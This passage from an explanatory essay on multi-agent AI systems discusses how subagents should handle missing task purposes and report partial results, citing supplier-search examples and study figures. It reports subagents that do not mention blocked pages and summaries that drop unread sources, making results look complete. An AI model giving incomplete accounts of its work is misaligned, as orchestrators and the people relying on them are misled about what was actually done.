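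If the missing requirement is the purpose of a supplier list, old orders are unlikely to contain it, so *p* is close to zero and there is little point in searching before asking. The orchestrator is also easier to interrupt than the manager, and it may already have the reason in its conversation. Claude Code subagents have no tool for asking the user questions, but those with a messaging tool can write to other agents, and the agent that launched a subagent can correct it while it works. In the 2025 research system, the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish before continuing, so it couldn't pass new information to them while they worked.

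Two of the model's assumptions fit poorly when the missing requirement is the purpose of the task. The model assumes that an agent knows a requirement is missing and can't complete its task without it, but a subagent told to list suppliers can return a list without realising that it needed to know what the list was for. The model also assumes that it's known how much a delay matters. This depends on the purpose, since a day's delay matters much more when parts are catching fire than when the manager is comparing prices. A developer could reduce the first problem by having a subagent ask the orchestrator whenever it can't write down a stopping condition at the start.

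### Handing back a partial result

A subagent can also return what it has and let the orchestrator decide whether to stop, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report a probability and let others act on it. Anthropic's research system works partly this way, with the lead agent deciding after each round of searches whether to do more research and starting new subagents if needed. In Claude Code, a resumed subagent keeps its full history, so returning early doesn't waste its work.

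The orchestrator can decide well only if it learns how the search went as well as what the search found. Stojanovska and colleagues looked at items where a website had refused to open a page. Single agents still answered about 73 percent of these correctly, compared with 54 percent when an orchestrator had to delegate. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another site, but an orchestrator receives only the subagent's final answer. In one case, an orchestrator sent a subagent to the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The subagent didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. Instructing subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

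Orchestrators also had trouble stopping when they had what they needed, so leaving the decision to them helps only if they make it well. On newer facts, they delegated the same task again after 8.8 percent of correct answers. GPT-5 did this much more often on some tasks, and on older questions about economic growth it delegated up to 54 percent of tasks again.

In the supplier search, a subagent might report that it found eleven firms in three of the five German directories, that the third directory added only one new name, that the fourth refused access, and that the fifth would take about 40 more calls. A manager who wanted a low price could reasonably stop there, while a recall team would want the other two directories searched. The subagent can write this report without knowing which of them it is working for. But when the search runs through two levels, the report from the Hamburg directory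 goes first to a middle subagent that doesn't know about the recall and has no reason to think gaps matter. If its summary mentions the eleven firms but omits the two unread directories, the orchestrator may assume the list is complete, even though it knows the manager needs every name.
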